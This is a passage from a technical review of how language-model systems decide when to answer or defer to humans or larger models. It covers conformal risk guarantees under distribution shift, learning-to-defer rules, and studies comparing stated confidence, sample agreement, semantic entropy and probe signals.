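All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. In the example with 1,000 answers, if contested cases rose from 10% to 30% of the total while the error rate in each group stayed the same, the overall risk would rise from 5% to 11%.

Salem and colleagues tested a milder change of this kind. They calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half were hard and 17% were easy. With a single threshold, the measured risk exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3 4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Most of Qwen's misses were probably small, because its average risk was 9.9%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model missed the target in any trial. Group guarantees still hold when the mix changes because the risk within each group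 stays the same.

They offer no such protection if the model's behaviour changes within a group. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B to reason step by step but kept the threshold they had set for the original prompt, 20.3% of its answers were wrong, about twice the target. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the answer rate fell from 67% to 36%. Rephrasing the prompt in a formal style had little effect, and the error rate at the old threshold was 7.8%. Engineers can't easily predict which changes will matter, so they need to test again even if they change only the prompt.

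An average across several new settings can hide failures in some of them. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested two language models in nine environments that differed from the calibration data, with three training runs of each model. The target error rate was 10%, with a 10% chance of exceeding it allowed. A certified threshold on an uncertainty score gave average error rates of 6.4% and 4.8% for the two models, but missed the target in 5 and 3 of their 27 tests. Conformal sets, which control set coverage instead of selective risk, did much worse, with error rates of 24.5% and 12.1% and misses in 14 and 9 tests.

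Shift can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that as inputs moved further from the training data, classifiers fell further short of the ideal trade-off between accuracy and answer rate. Their experiments included cancer-detection images from a different hospital. A new threshold can bring the error rate back to its target, but the system has to defer more often because its score is worse at separating easy cases from hard ones.

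A learned combination can also become inaccurate after a shift, because its weights depend on how common each signal was among right and wrong answers in the old data. In the odds calculation for Case A, a stated confidence of 95% was twice as common among right answers as among wrong ones, which gave a 67% chance of being right. If the model later states 95% equally often whether it is right or wrong, the true chance is 50%, but the combination still gives 67%. Similarly, *Conformal Thinking* warns that a second deferral threshold that worked on the calibration data may start removing mostly right answers after a shift. Resetting only the final threshold doesn't fix these faults, so the engineer should also refit the combination if there are enough new labels.

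Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from a general multiple-choice benchmark to science questions and measured how many new labels were needed to set the threshold for answering. With the old threshold, the model answered 29% of the new questions. With new labels alone, it could answer none after 25 labels, 28% after 50, 56% after 100 and 70% after 500. Pooling old and new labels helped when there were only 25 or 50 new ones, but with 500 it lowered the answer rate from 70% to 42%.

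To detect gradual changes, the engineer can keep labelling a random sample of recent cases. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses such samples to calculate an upper bound on selective risk that stays valid however often the engineer checks it. Repeated checks give an ordinary 95% bound more chances to fail. The labels have to include cases the system answered, because deferral produces human judgements only on the cases it declined. A team could review thousands of deferred cases without learning whether the system's answers had become less accurate.

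## The case for deciding by who would take over

A guaranteed error rate covers the answers the AI gives, but not what happens to the cases it defers. The four signals are similarly limited because they describe only the model. An engineer who combined them perfectly and knew that the answer in Case A had a 67% chance of being right would still need to know whether the person taking over would do better.

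### Comparing the model with the receiver

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed learning to defer. Earlier methods charged a fixed penalty for every case the model declined. Learning to defer replaces this penalty with the loss from the decision of whoever takes over, and Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent when that loss is the same for every case. In one of their examples, a model is uncertain about melanomas that lack pigment and would normally pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should answer instead.

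Let p be the model's chance of being right on a case, e the receiver's chance, and k the cost of asking. The system should defer when

e − k > p

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) prove the version without k in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. They note that one can add a penalty for asking that varies by case.

Suppose asking a person in Case A carries a penalty of 0.1. The AI shouldn't ask someone who is right 75% of the time on such cases, because 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65, which is less than the 0.67 for answering itself. It should ask someone who is right 90% of the time, because 0.90 − 0.1 = 0.80, which is more.

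This is Chow's rule with a deferral cost that varies by case. Deferring leads to an error with probability 1 − e and adds a cost of k, so its expected cost is c = 1 − e + k. Chow's threshold of 1 − c then becomes e − k. The table applies this rule to both running examples, using the 73% estimate for Case B from the earlier odds calculation.

| Receiver's accuracy | Total deferral cost | Threshold for answering | Case A (67%) | Case B (73%) |
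|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35 | 65% | answer | answer |
| 80% | 0.30 | 70% | defer | answer |
| 85% | 0.25 | 75% | defer | defer |
| 90% | 0.20 | 80% | defer | defer |

Therefore, if asking accounts for 0.1 of the 0.2 deferral cost used in earlier examples, the person who takes over is assumed to have a 90% chance of being right on every case.

Real people aren't equally accurate on every case. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, people working without help did worse on examples where the model's conformal sets were larger. The signals can therefore carry some information about the receiver, though only because the same cases are hard for both the model and the receiver. If a reviewer is right on 90% of all cases but only 60% of those with split samples, deferring Case A raises the expected loss from 0.33 to 0.50.

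The receiver may also know things the model doesn't, such as a patient's history, or be biased against a particular group. Madras and colleagues point out that if the receiver is biased, a less biased model should defer less often on that group's cases.

### Training a model to defer

An engineer can estimate p and e separately and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag instead train one model to do both, by adding "defer" as an extra output alongside the possible answers. The loss on each training case is

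loss = −ln P(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] · ln P(defer)

They prove that the best possible model under this loss gives "defer" a probability of e/(1 + e), and gives each answer its chance of being right divided by 1 + e. With a 90% accurate person, the top answer in Case A would get 0.67/1.9, or about 0.35, and "defer" would get 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. The model defers because that output is larger. It would also defer to the 75% person, because this version of the loss leaves out the cost of asking.

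Training the model and the deferral rule together helps most when the model is too simple to do well everywhere. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases, where the expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the model can only separate classes with a straight line. If the model is trained without regard to the expert, it learns a compromise line that fits neither group. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can fit the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. An engineer who uses a finished language model can't train it this way, but can still estimate the model's accuracy and the expert's and compare them.

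### When the model's own confidence is enough

The receiver is often a larger model, and the chain of models is then called a cascade. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the same rule as above, with k as the cost of running the second model. Many cascades ignore the second model's accuracy and defer whenever the first model's confidence is low, and this often works well.

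Jitkrittum and colleagues show that deciding by the first model's confidence alone loses nothing if its weakest cases are also those where switching models gains the most. This holds when the second model is equally accurate on every case, or when its accuracy falls more slowly than the first's. If the first model is right on 90%, 70% and 50% of three kinds of case, and the second on 95%, 85% and 75%, switching gains 5, 15 and 25 points. But if the second model's figures are 95%, 65% and 40%, switching gains 5 points on the first kind and loses 5 and 10 on the others, so deferring the least confident cases would be the worst choice.

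They tested this with a small general image classifier that could defer to a larger one. The larger model was trained on all the dog images in a standard collection and a varying share of the other images. When it had trained on all the other images too, considering its confidence as well as the small model's brought little benefit. When it had trained on only 4% or 2% of them, considering both improved accuracy significantly, because the system stopped sending pictures of other things to a dog specialist.

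Confidence also failed in two other settings. When some classes had random labels, both models could only guess, so deferring those cases wasted computation. When some classes were rare in training but common in testing, the larger model did better on the rare ones, but the first model's confidence didn't reliably identify them.

Comparing the two models' confidence requires running both on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, when the second would do better. In all three settings, this worked better than deciding by confidence. But with a less specialised second model, trained on 8% of the other images, one version of the network overfitted its training data, even though it had only two small hidden layers.

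These experiments used image classifiers, but the condition applies to any model and the model or person it defers to. An engineer whose model defers to a larger general-purpose language model may lose little by looking only at the first model's confidence. Human reviewers are more likely to be specialists, so their strengths matter more in deciding when to defer.

### Choosing whom to ask

When several candidates could take over, the system also has to choose between them. In *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, Verma, Barrejon and Nalisnick (2023) use conformal prediction to select a subset of experts to consult when the system defers.

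Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, use the conformal set to choose which expert to ask. If the set contains only one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it compares the experts' accuracy on past cases where both the right answer and the expert's answer were in the current set, and asks the most accurate one. A dermatologist with a mediocre overall record may be the best at distinguishing the two conditions in a particular set.

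The method needs no training beyond that of the original model, and an engineer can add or remove experts by adding or removing their records. On images of skin conditions, it used 840 labels per expert, while the trained methods it was compared with used 8,000. It was more accurate than all of them with two of the three image models tested, but the experts in that test were synthetic, with accuracies from 14% to 80%. On everyday images labelled by real people, it was only about as accurate as the trained methods.

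The score is flawed because it ignores errors outside the set. Suppose an expert saw 40 cases of the two conditions in a set, got 18 right, confused the two conditions twice, and named a condition outside the set 20 times. The method gives this expert a score of 18/20, or 90%, although the expert was right only 45% of the time.

The method also chooses the best available expert without checking whether that person is better than the model. In Case A, the set contains two answers, so the system would defer even if every expert were less than 67% accurate. Bary and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the miss rate α that gives the best overall accuracy, but they use the same α for every case.

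The deferral decision can be uncertain too. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* (Fang and Nalisnick, 2026) warns that a badly fitted deferral rule can jeopardise the whole system. It applies conformal prediction to the rule, so that the output can be a set of decisions or an interval instead of a single "defer" or "answer". An earlier workshop version tested two uses of this uncertainty, abstention and consensus. In a case like A, if the receiver's accuracy might be anywhere from 70% to 90%, neither "answer" nor "defer" is clearly right. The system could then get answers from both the model and the person and accept them only if they match, but this would use the person's time whatever the result.

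### When reviewers are busy

The cost of asking also depends on how many cases are already waiting. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model whose deferred questions join a queue for human experts. Each deferral costs the review itself plus the extra waiting it causes. The best policy defers when the model's accuracy at its current level of sample agreement is below

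1 − (cost of review + cost of extra waiting) / cost of an error

so the threshold falls as the queue grows.

For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.1 for a review, and 0.01 per time step for each waiting case, and reviewers finish a case every two steps on average. If no more cases are due, adding one to an empty queue increases the waiting penalty by about 0.02, so the threshold is about 88% and the system defers Case A. If 14 cases are already waiting, the increase is about 0.30, so the threshold is about 60% and the system answers Case A.

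Saketos and colleagues also do without a labelled calibration set. Their system estimates the model's accuracy at each level of agreement from the experts' answers, which it gets only for deferred cases. If it overestimated accuracy at one level early on, it might stop deferring there and never get the labels needed to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a lower confidence bound on accuracy, which starts at zero and rises as labels arrive. They prove that its total extra cost, compared with a policy given the true accuracies, grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, so the extra cost per question shrinks towards zero.

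They tested the algorithm on maths and medical questions with Qwen models. On the medical questions, allowing for the queue made no difference when experts cleared every deferred case before the next one arrived, but it was essential for keeping costs low when the experts were slower.

In the model, experts are always right, so it can't address the choice between a reviewer who is right 75% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time. Accuracy at each level of agreement is also assumed to stay constant, so a drop would go unnoticed at a level where the system no longer deferred.

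### Showing the person the conformal set

When the system defers a case, it can show the person its conformal set. In Case A, the reviewer would see two answers, one given by six of the ten samples and the other by three. This changes e, because the relevant figure is now the person's accuracy when shown the set.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that it isn't clear how a person should use such a set. Someone with a calibrated probability for each answer can weigh the consequences of different errors directly, but a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. People may also wrongly take the 90% coverage rate as the chance that this particular set contains the right answer. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared sets with labels from several experts and found that the sets reliably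 covered the true class but often included unlikely ones.

Babbar, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams*, report experiments with 120 people in total. In the first study, 30 people classified 18 images, with half seeing the model's top answer and half seeing a conformal set. Both groups were right 76% of the time, but those who saw sets rated their trust in the model at 8.0 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for the others. This study found an improvement only in people's ratings, although the paper's abstract suggests that sets improve team performance. With 15 people per group, the study could easily have missed a small difference in accuracy.

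Babbar and colleagues then combined sets with deferral. Their system first selects the cases to leave entirely to the person, then calibrates its sets on the rest. The sets are smaller because the hardest cases are gone. In one test, deferring 20% of images reduced the average set from 3.75 labels to 2.36.

In a second study, 60 people classified 15 images. Those who saw sets for every image were right 67% of the time, and those who saw smaller sets for 12 images and no set for the other three were right 76% of the time. On the three deferred images, the ordinary sets contained only wrong answers, and people who saw them chose one of those answers 93% of the time. People who saw no set did better, but the reported averages imply they were still right less than a third of the time. Removing the misleading advice helped, but these people weren't well suited to take over those images.

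The experimenters had chosen images on which the smaller sets or deferral should help. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* criticises this choice because the coverage guarantee doesn't hold for hand-picked images. Its own larger experiment used randomly chosen images and texts. It assigned 450 people to three tasks and gave them either no help, the model's top three answers, or a conformal set with the same coverage as those three answers. Conformal sets gave the highest accuracy on all three tasks. For instance, people identifying emotions in online comments were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three answers.

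This is good evidence that people can use the sets, but weaker evidence for deferring to people. The model alone was right about 67% of the emotions, so sending every comment to a person with a conformal set would have lowered accuracy by about eight points, even if asking were free. The model also beat people with sets at classifying names in text. People did better than the model only at recognising objects photographed from unusual angles. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might do better.

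The sets also helped people most when they contained a single answer. A system that defers only when the set has several answers would answer the single-answer cases itself, so its reviewers would miss much of the benefit measured in the experiment.

Jessica Hullman described another image-labelling experiment on a statistics blog in 2024. People labelled images with no prediction, the model's top answer and its probability, its top ten answers and their probabilities, or a conformal set. On images like those in the model's training data, the sets had little advantage over the other two kinds of help and sometimes reduced accuracy. On distorted images they helped slightly, even though the sets averaged about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones. An engineer would therefore have to measure the benefit of sets for each task, including on the unusual cases the system is most likely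 to defer.

### Estimating the receiver's accuracy

All these methods depend on knowing how well the receiver performs, which is often harder to measure than the model's accuracy. An engineer can run a model on thousands of labelled cases overnight, while a specialist has to be paid to work through them. The measurements also go out of date as people tire, learn or leave. Receivers' accuracy on a random sample may also differ from their accuracy on deferred cases, which tend to be harder and may arrive with the model's suggestions attached.

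A fixed deferral cost doesn't avoid this problem, because it assumes a constant accuracy without checking it. Even a rough estimate may be better. In Case A, with an asking cost of 0.1, the engineer only needs to know whether the receiver is right more than 77% of the time. If a reviewer gets 45 of 50 similar cases right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%, which is enough to justify deferring. A reviewer whose true accuracy is 75% would be hard to distinguish from one at 77%, but wrongly deferring to that person adds only 0.02 to the expected loss. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove the general result that the loss from a wrong decision equals the amount by which the case falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

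Some methods also reduce the number of labels needed. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since research has found common patterns in how people decide. Bary and colleagues describe methods that work when each expert has labelled only some cases, and others that estimate a new expert's strengths from a few of their decisions. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites newer work on experts who vary over time and data whose patterns change.

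These methods still need an independent check on the reviewer. If the system treats the reviewer's answers as correct, as in the queueing model, a decline in the reviewer's accuracy will look like a change in the AI's. Mixing cases with known answers into the reviewer's queue would expose the decline, but each takes time the reviewer could have spent on a real case.

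## Whether the signals carry different information

The system needs an estimate of its own chance of being right, no matter who takes over the cases it defers. A second signal improves that estimate only if it helps separate right answers from wrong ones among cases that the first signal scores alike. Several experiments have measured two signals on the same questions, so their results can show whether this happens.

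### Stated confidence and agreement in reasoning models

Del and colleagues tested stated confidence and sample agreement on 17 tasks with three open reasoning models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3 30B and an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1). They collected ten answers to each question, each with a stated confidence, and repeatedly drew smaller batches from these to see how the signals improved with more samples. The system gave the majority answer, breaking ties at random. They averaged the stated confidence over the samples that gave this answer, and the combined score was the plain average of stated confidence and agreement. The table gives AUROCs averaged over models and tasks.

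| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, two samples | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated confidence, eight samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, two samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, eight samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both, two samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
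| Both, eight samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, using both signals together with two samples worked better than using either one alone with eight. The same was true on 14 of the 17 individual tasks. The exceptions were law, a set of graduate-level science questions and AIME, a maths competition.

Agreement between samples still added to stated confidence when gpt-oss reasoned at length, although it was a weaker signal than when the model reasoned briefly for the same total number of tokens. It might have added little, because a reasoning model considers and discards many possible answers before it settles on one, so a single run could already contain most of what further samples would reveal. Asking the model to reread and judge its own reasoning in a second pass helped much less. In mathematics, the best version of this scored 0.738, compared with 0.732 for asking for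 a confidence figure along with the answer.

In mathematics, the rise in AUROC from 0.713 to 0.842 overstates the benefit of combining the two signals. About 0.02 of it comes from using a second sample, and much of the rest comes from AIME, which has only 60 questions but makes up a third of the average. With two samples, AUROC on AIME was 0.67 for stated confidence, 0.83 for agreement and 0.90 for both together, so switching to agreement alone would have given most of the improvement. On the other two maths tasks, which have over 1,300 questions each, adding agreement to stated confidence raised AUROC by about 0.05, similar to the gain in the other areas.

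Del and colleagues also measured the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two signals. The correlation rose with the number of samples and was lowest in mathematics. Most of the improvement came with the second sample, so they conclude that the signals complement each other most when they are least correlated. The table supports this only partly. As the number of samples rose from two to eight, the combined score's lead over stated confidence fell from 0.108 to 0.070 in mathematics but barely changed in the humanities (0.045 to 0.044), although the correlation rose there too.

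### How much of the gain comes from breaking ties

Two samples either match or differ, so agreement can only be 1 or 0.5, and many cases tie. Suppose the two samples match for 90% of right answers and 49% of wrong ones. If we pair every right answer with every wrong one, agreement ranks the right answer higher in 46% of pairs (0.90 × 0.51) and lower in 5% (0.10 × 0.49), and the other 49% are ties. AUROC counts a tie as half, which gives 0.705, almost exactly the figure for mathematics. If stated confidence were used only to break ties, and ranked the right answer higher in 73% of them, which is about its success rate overall, AUROC would rise to 0.82, most of the way to 0.842.

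Stated confidence also produces many ties. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3 32B used only eight different confidence values when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. On four datasets, it used between eight and 12 values. On the film reviews, one threshold rejected 23.6% of cases and left an accuracy of 97.9%, but reaching at least 98% required the next threshold, which rejected 39.7%.

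Ties can also distort comparisons between signals. One common measure is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of cases rejected. When ties leave the points on the curve far apart, joining them with straight lines scores the signal as if it had thresholds between them. Merdjanovska and colleagues argue that the points should be joined with steps instead. In their comparison of five methods, agreement among four samples ranked first with straight lines but last with steps.

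Del and colleagues varied the weight on agreement between 0 and 1 and found nearly the same AUROC for every mixture, with a drop only when one signal had no weight. This result, which they present as evidence of robustness, is the clearest sign that ties matter, because a signal with a very small weight can do little except break ties and near-ties in the other one. With two samples and a weight of 0.1, for example, agreement can only reverse differences in stated confidence of less than 6 percentage points. If such a small weight captures nearly the whole gain, most of the gain over stated confidence comes from cases with equal or almost equal stated confidence.

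Changing the weights can reorder a right and a wrong answer only if the two signals rank them in opposite orders. If AUROC barely changes when the weights do, then such pairs are rare, or the two signals are right about them roughly equally often. Case A has a stated confidence of 95% and an agreement of 0.6, while Case B has a stated confidence of 55% and an agreement of 1, so the plain average gives both 0.775. More weight on agreement favours Case B, and more weight on stated confidence favours Case A. Del and colleagues' results give no general reason to prefer either weighting, though they are averaged over three models and could hide an advantage for one weighting in a single model.

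Breaking ties is useful, but a finer version of a single signal might do it too. Merdjanovska and colleagues, like Fan and colleagues, made such a version by averaging over the possible digits. The new score took at least 630 different values on each dataset. The area under the accuracy curve, which penalises ties, rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. In Del and colleagues' experiment, averaging eight stated confidences also made that signal finer, and adding agreement still raised AUROC by 0.037 to 0.070. Ties therefore explain a good part of the gain with two samples but probably not all of it, so agreement seems to carry some information that stated confidence lacks.

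### When voting changes the answer

Comparing two samples with eight is also complicated because the system's answers differ. With two samples and random tie-breaking, the delivered answer is in effect a single random sample, so it is no more accurate than drawing one sample. Voting among eight samples corrects some errors.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. A single sample is wrong 30% of the time. Two samples differ 42% of the time, so disagreement flags many of these errors. A vote among eight samples is wrong only about 13% of the time. Across many questions, the errors that remain after a vote are disproportionately ones the model repeats, which agreement is worst at detecting. The AUROC for eight samples is therefore based on fewer errors than the AUROC for two, and those errors are harder to detect.

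A system that uses two samples and both signals can therefore rank its own answers better than a system that uses eight samples, but still perform worse overall. The total loss from errors and deferrals is a better basis for comparing them because it also reflects the quality of the answers.

Weighting a majority vote by the model's stated confidence can also make the chosen answer more accurate. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled GPT-4.1 nano 16 times per question on eight classification tasks. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence was right 78.3% of the time. This is a good reason to collect both signals for choosing answers, but it isn't evidence that combining them would be better for deciding which answers to defer.

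### Semantic entropy and a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues studied a different pair of signals, semantic entropy from ten samples and a correctness probe, which is a classifier they trained on the model's internal activations just before it starts to answer. They tested four models with three to eight billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks (trivia, biomedical research and medical exams). They combined the two scores with a logistic regression. The table gives the AUROCs on trivia and the rank correlation between the two signals.

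| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Both | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that combining the signals generally helps. This fairly describes the gains over baselines that take less compute. On trivia, adding the probe to the answer's average likelihood raised the mean AUROC from 0.646 to 0.806. But the probe alone scored 0.801, so adding the likelihood to it improved the score by only 0.005.

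The results for semantic entropy are mixed. The combination beat the better of its two components in only five of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, all with Qwen or Gemma. Averaged over the four models, it raised semantic entropy's AUROC from 0.826 to 0.839 on trivia but lowered it from 0.760 to 0.744 on the biomedical questions and from 0.702 to 0.691 on the medical exams. Each test set had only 150 questions, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

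The worst result was for Ministral on the medical exams, where semantic entropy scored 0.772, the probe 0.569 and the combination 0.628. A well-fitted combination would have largely ignored the probe. This one probably gave the probe too much weight because Phillips and colleagues trained both on the same 700 questions, and a probe looks more reliable on its training questions than on new ones. They describe this bias as mild, but it may have been substantial here. Fitting the combination to the probe's predictions on held-out questions would avoid it.

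They also checked whether the system met its error targets. For targets between 5% and 30%, they set a threshold on 150 calibration questions and measured the average gap between the target and the actual error rate on the test questions. With Ministral on the biomedical questions, scores based only on entropy or likelihood didn't get the error rate below 15% unless the model answered very few questions, and the actual error rate stayed well above the strictest targets. Adding the probe narrowed the average gap from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points for likelihood, but only from 7.1 to 6.1 for semantic entropy. With Qwen on the same benchmark, adding the probe to semantic entropy widened the gap from 19.7 to 38.9 points.

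On the medical exams, the models were right only 17% to 23% of the time, and the probe didn't reliably help semantic entropy meet its targets. Phillips and colleagues suggest that a probe is harder to calibrate when the model is so often wrong. The result is also partly due to their measure, which treats a system that defers every question as if it had answered them all. Gemma's combined score had a gap of 66 points, apparently because no threshold met any of the targets and the system answered nothing, which would make it useless but not unsafe. The combined score's AUROC had actually risen, from 0.701 to 0.789.

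### Why low correlation is weak evidence

Phillips and colleagues take the moderate correlations in the table as a sign that the two signals capture complementary aspects of uncertainty. But the correlations don't predict which models benefit from combining them. Llama, Ministral and Qwen all had correlations of about 0.5, yet the combination did worse than semantic entropy alone for Llama and Ministral and better than either signal alone for Qwen.

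Low correlation between two signals doesn't guarantee that combining them will help, because one of them may be mostly noise. A random number is uncorrelated with any signal and adds nothing to it. A weak signal can be almost as useless. Suppose two signals have AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.60, and a correlation of 0.3 among right answers and among wrong ones. If their scores follow bell curves of equal width, the best weighted combination has an AUROC of 0.80, the same as the first signal alone. If both signals had AUROCs of 0.80 and the same correlation, the best combination would reach 0.85.

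Ties in one signal can also lower the correlation. Suppose two sampled answers match on 90% of questions and no two questions have the same stated confidence. Kendall's tau between agreement and stated confidence then can't exceed 0.42, even if it is adjusted for ties and the two signals never rank questions in opposite orders. Ties in stated confidence or more samples can raise this limit. Part of the rise in correlation that Del and colleagues found may therefore come from measuring agreement more finely.

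Another problem with a correlation over all questions is that any two good signals will correlate, because both track correctness. With Llama's AUROCs on trivia, the bell-curve model gives a correlation of about 0.3 even if the signals are unrelated among right answers and among wrong ones. Only the rest of the measured 0.51 suggests that the signals overlap. On these assumptions, a well-fitted combination would have reached an AUROC of about 0.91 instead of 0.863, which again suggests a problem with the fitting.

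The correlation between stated and token confidence is lower still. Zhang and colleagues measured both on eight classification tasks with 30 models, and the correlation across individual questions averaged 0.135. When they averaged each signal over all the questions in a setting and compared settings, the correlation was 0.48. A developer who looked only at these averages would greatly overestimate how well the two signals agree on an individual question.

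Coarse scores seem to explain much of this. The correlation tended to be higher when a model's stated confidence varied more. Models tuned to follow instructions often gave nearly every answer a high stated confidence and a token probability close to 1, which left little variation to correlate. Prompts containing criticism, praise or irrelevant text raised stated confidence and reduced its correlation with token confidence, so the two signals differed more but were no more informative.

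Zhang and colleagues recommend deferring, or drawing more samples, when stated confidence is much higher than token confidence. Their advice would apply to a version of Case A in which the token probabilities were also low. But they didn't test whether such answers are wrong more often than you would expect from either signal alone.

High correlation doesn't rule out a useful gain. The smoothed confidence score that Merdjanovska and colleagues built had an average rank correlation of 0.89 with the original scores. On the film reviews, it reached 98% accuracy while rejecting 28.1% of cases, compared with 39.7% for the original scores. Comparing the fitted combination with the best single signal on fresh labelled cases is a better test than any correlation.

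### When self-verification adds to likelihood

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) examined whether it is worth running a model a second time to check its own answer. The second run produced P(True), the model's probability that its answer is true. Phalod compared this with the likelihood of the chosen option, averaged or summed over its tokens, which needs no second run. Phalod tested five models with one to eight billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. The table gives some of the AUROCs.

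| Model and benchmark | Average likelihood | Summed likelihood | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, science | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Phi-2, science | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| Qwen 7B, misconceptions | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B, misconceptions | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, misconceptions | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |

Self-verification worked best for Qwen 7B on the science questions. At an error rate of 10%, it let the model answer 46% of the questions, compared with 33% for summed likelihood and less than 1% for average likelihood. Summed likelihood worked better on the misconceptions, where the wording of the self-verification check also mattered more. Rephrasing the check as an audit raised its AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620 for a smaller Qwen model. Phalod suggests that self-verification may catch errors in a model's reasoning but not its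 false beliefs, but acknowledges that the two benchmarks also differ in other ways.

These results show when self-verification can replace likelihood, but they don't directly show when using both would help, because Phalod compared the signals without combining them. A signal that does badly alone can still be useful in combination. For example, TinyLlama's self-verification AUROC of 0.363 means it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. A regression fitted to labelled cases could reverse the score, raising the AUROC to 0.637, better than either likelihood score. But the reversed score would be harmful on any task where the model checks its answers properly.

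As with voting, the signals also scored different answers. Self-verification scored the option with the highest average likelihood, while summed likelihood scored the option with the highest summed likelihood. For Phi-2 on the science questions, self-verification ranked answers better. But when the model answered 80% of the questions, the error rate was 38.7% with self-verification and 32.7% with summed likelihood, probably because summed likelihood picked the right option more often.

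*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) combines agreement, stated confidence and P(True) by averaging their ranks. For GPT-4.1 mini on graduate-level science questions, the three signals had rank correlations with correctness of 0.31, 0.21 and 0.19, and the combination had the lowest calibration error. But the test used only 50 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.54, which is too wide to establish which signal is best or whether combining them helps.

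### Correlations with conformal set size

Few published studies report correlations between conformal set size and the other signals, and none seem to report them for individual questions answered by language models. Ye and colleagues converted entropy to an equivalent number of options and compared it with set size. But they compared the two on coverage and calibration error, which don't show whether both measures rank the same questions as uncertain.

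One of the few measurements comes from astronomy. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* reports that prediction set size had a correlation of 0.15 with the entropy of a second model's predictions and 0.30 with the entropy of labels from human experts. Images with high model entropy tended to have larger sets, but images with low model entropy appeared about equally at every set size.

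This is weak evidence that set size carries separate information. The test set had about 157 images, so the 95% confidence interval for the first correlation includes zero. The sets and the entropy came from different neural networks, which would lower the correlation even if the two measures were equivalent. The data also had only three classes, and set size changed sharply with small changes in the coverage target. Almost every set had one label at 84% coverage, but many had two or three at 85%.

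*Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this coarseness by using the coverage levels at which each answer enters the set, rather than counting the answers at one level. In its classification experiments, the resulting scores often recovered useful ranking information that set size had lost. An engineer who finds that set size adds little to another signal should therefore check whether a finer conformal score adds more.

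Set size and entropy can even move in opposite directions. *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) reports that, in classifiers trained to produce small sets, further training after accuracy had stopped improving lowered the entropy of the predictions but made the sets larger. This compares versions of a model, so it doesn't show how the two signals would rank individual cases.

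When prediction sets are built from repeated samples, the relationship between set size and agreement depends heavily on the conformal score. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) scores each answer by its rank among the samples, so calibration produces a single number M, and each set contains the M most common answers. If M is 1, every set has one answer, so set size can't correlate with agreement. When M exceeds the number of different answers sampled, the method also adds a warning that the right answer may be missing. If M is 2, Case A, whose samples are split, gets its two most common answers and no warning, while Case B, whose samples are unanimous, gets its one answer and a warning. A system that deferred on the warning would therefore answer Case A and defer on Case B.

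## Errors on which all the signals look confident

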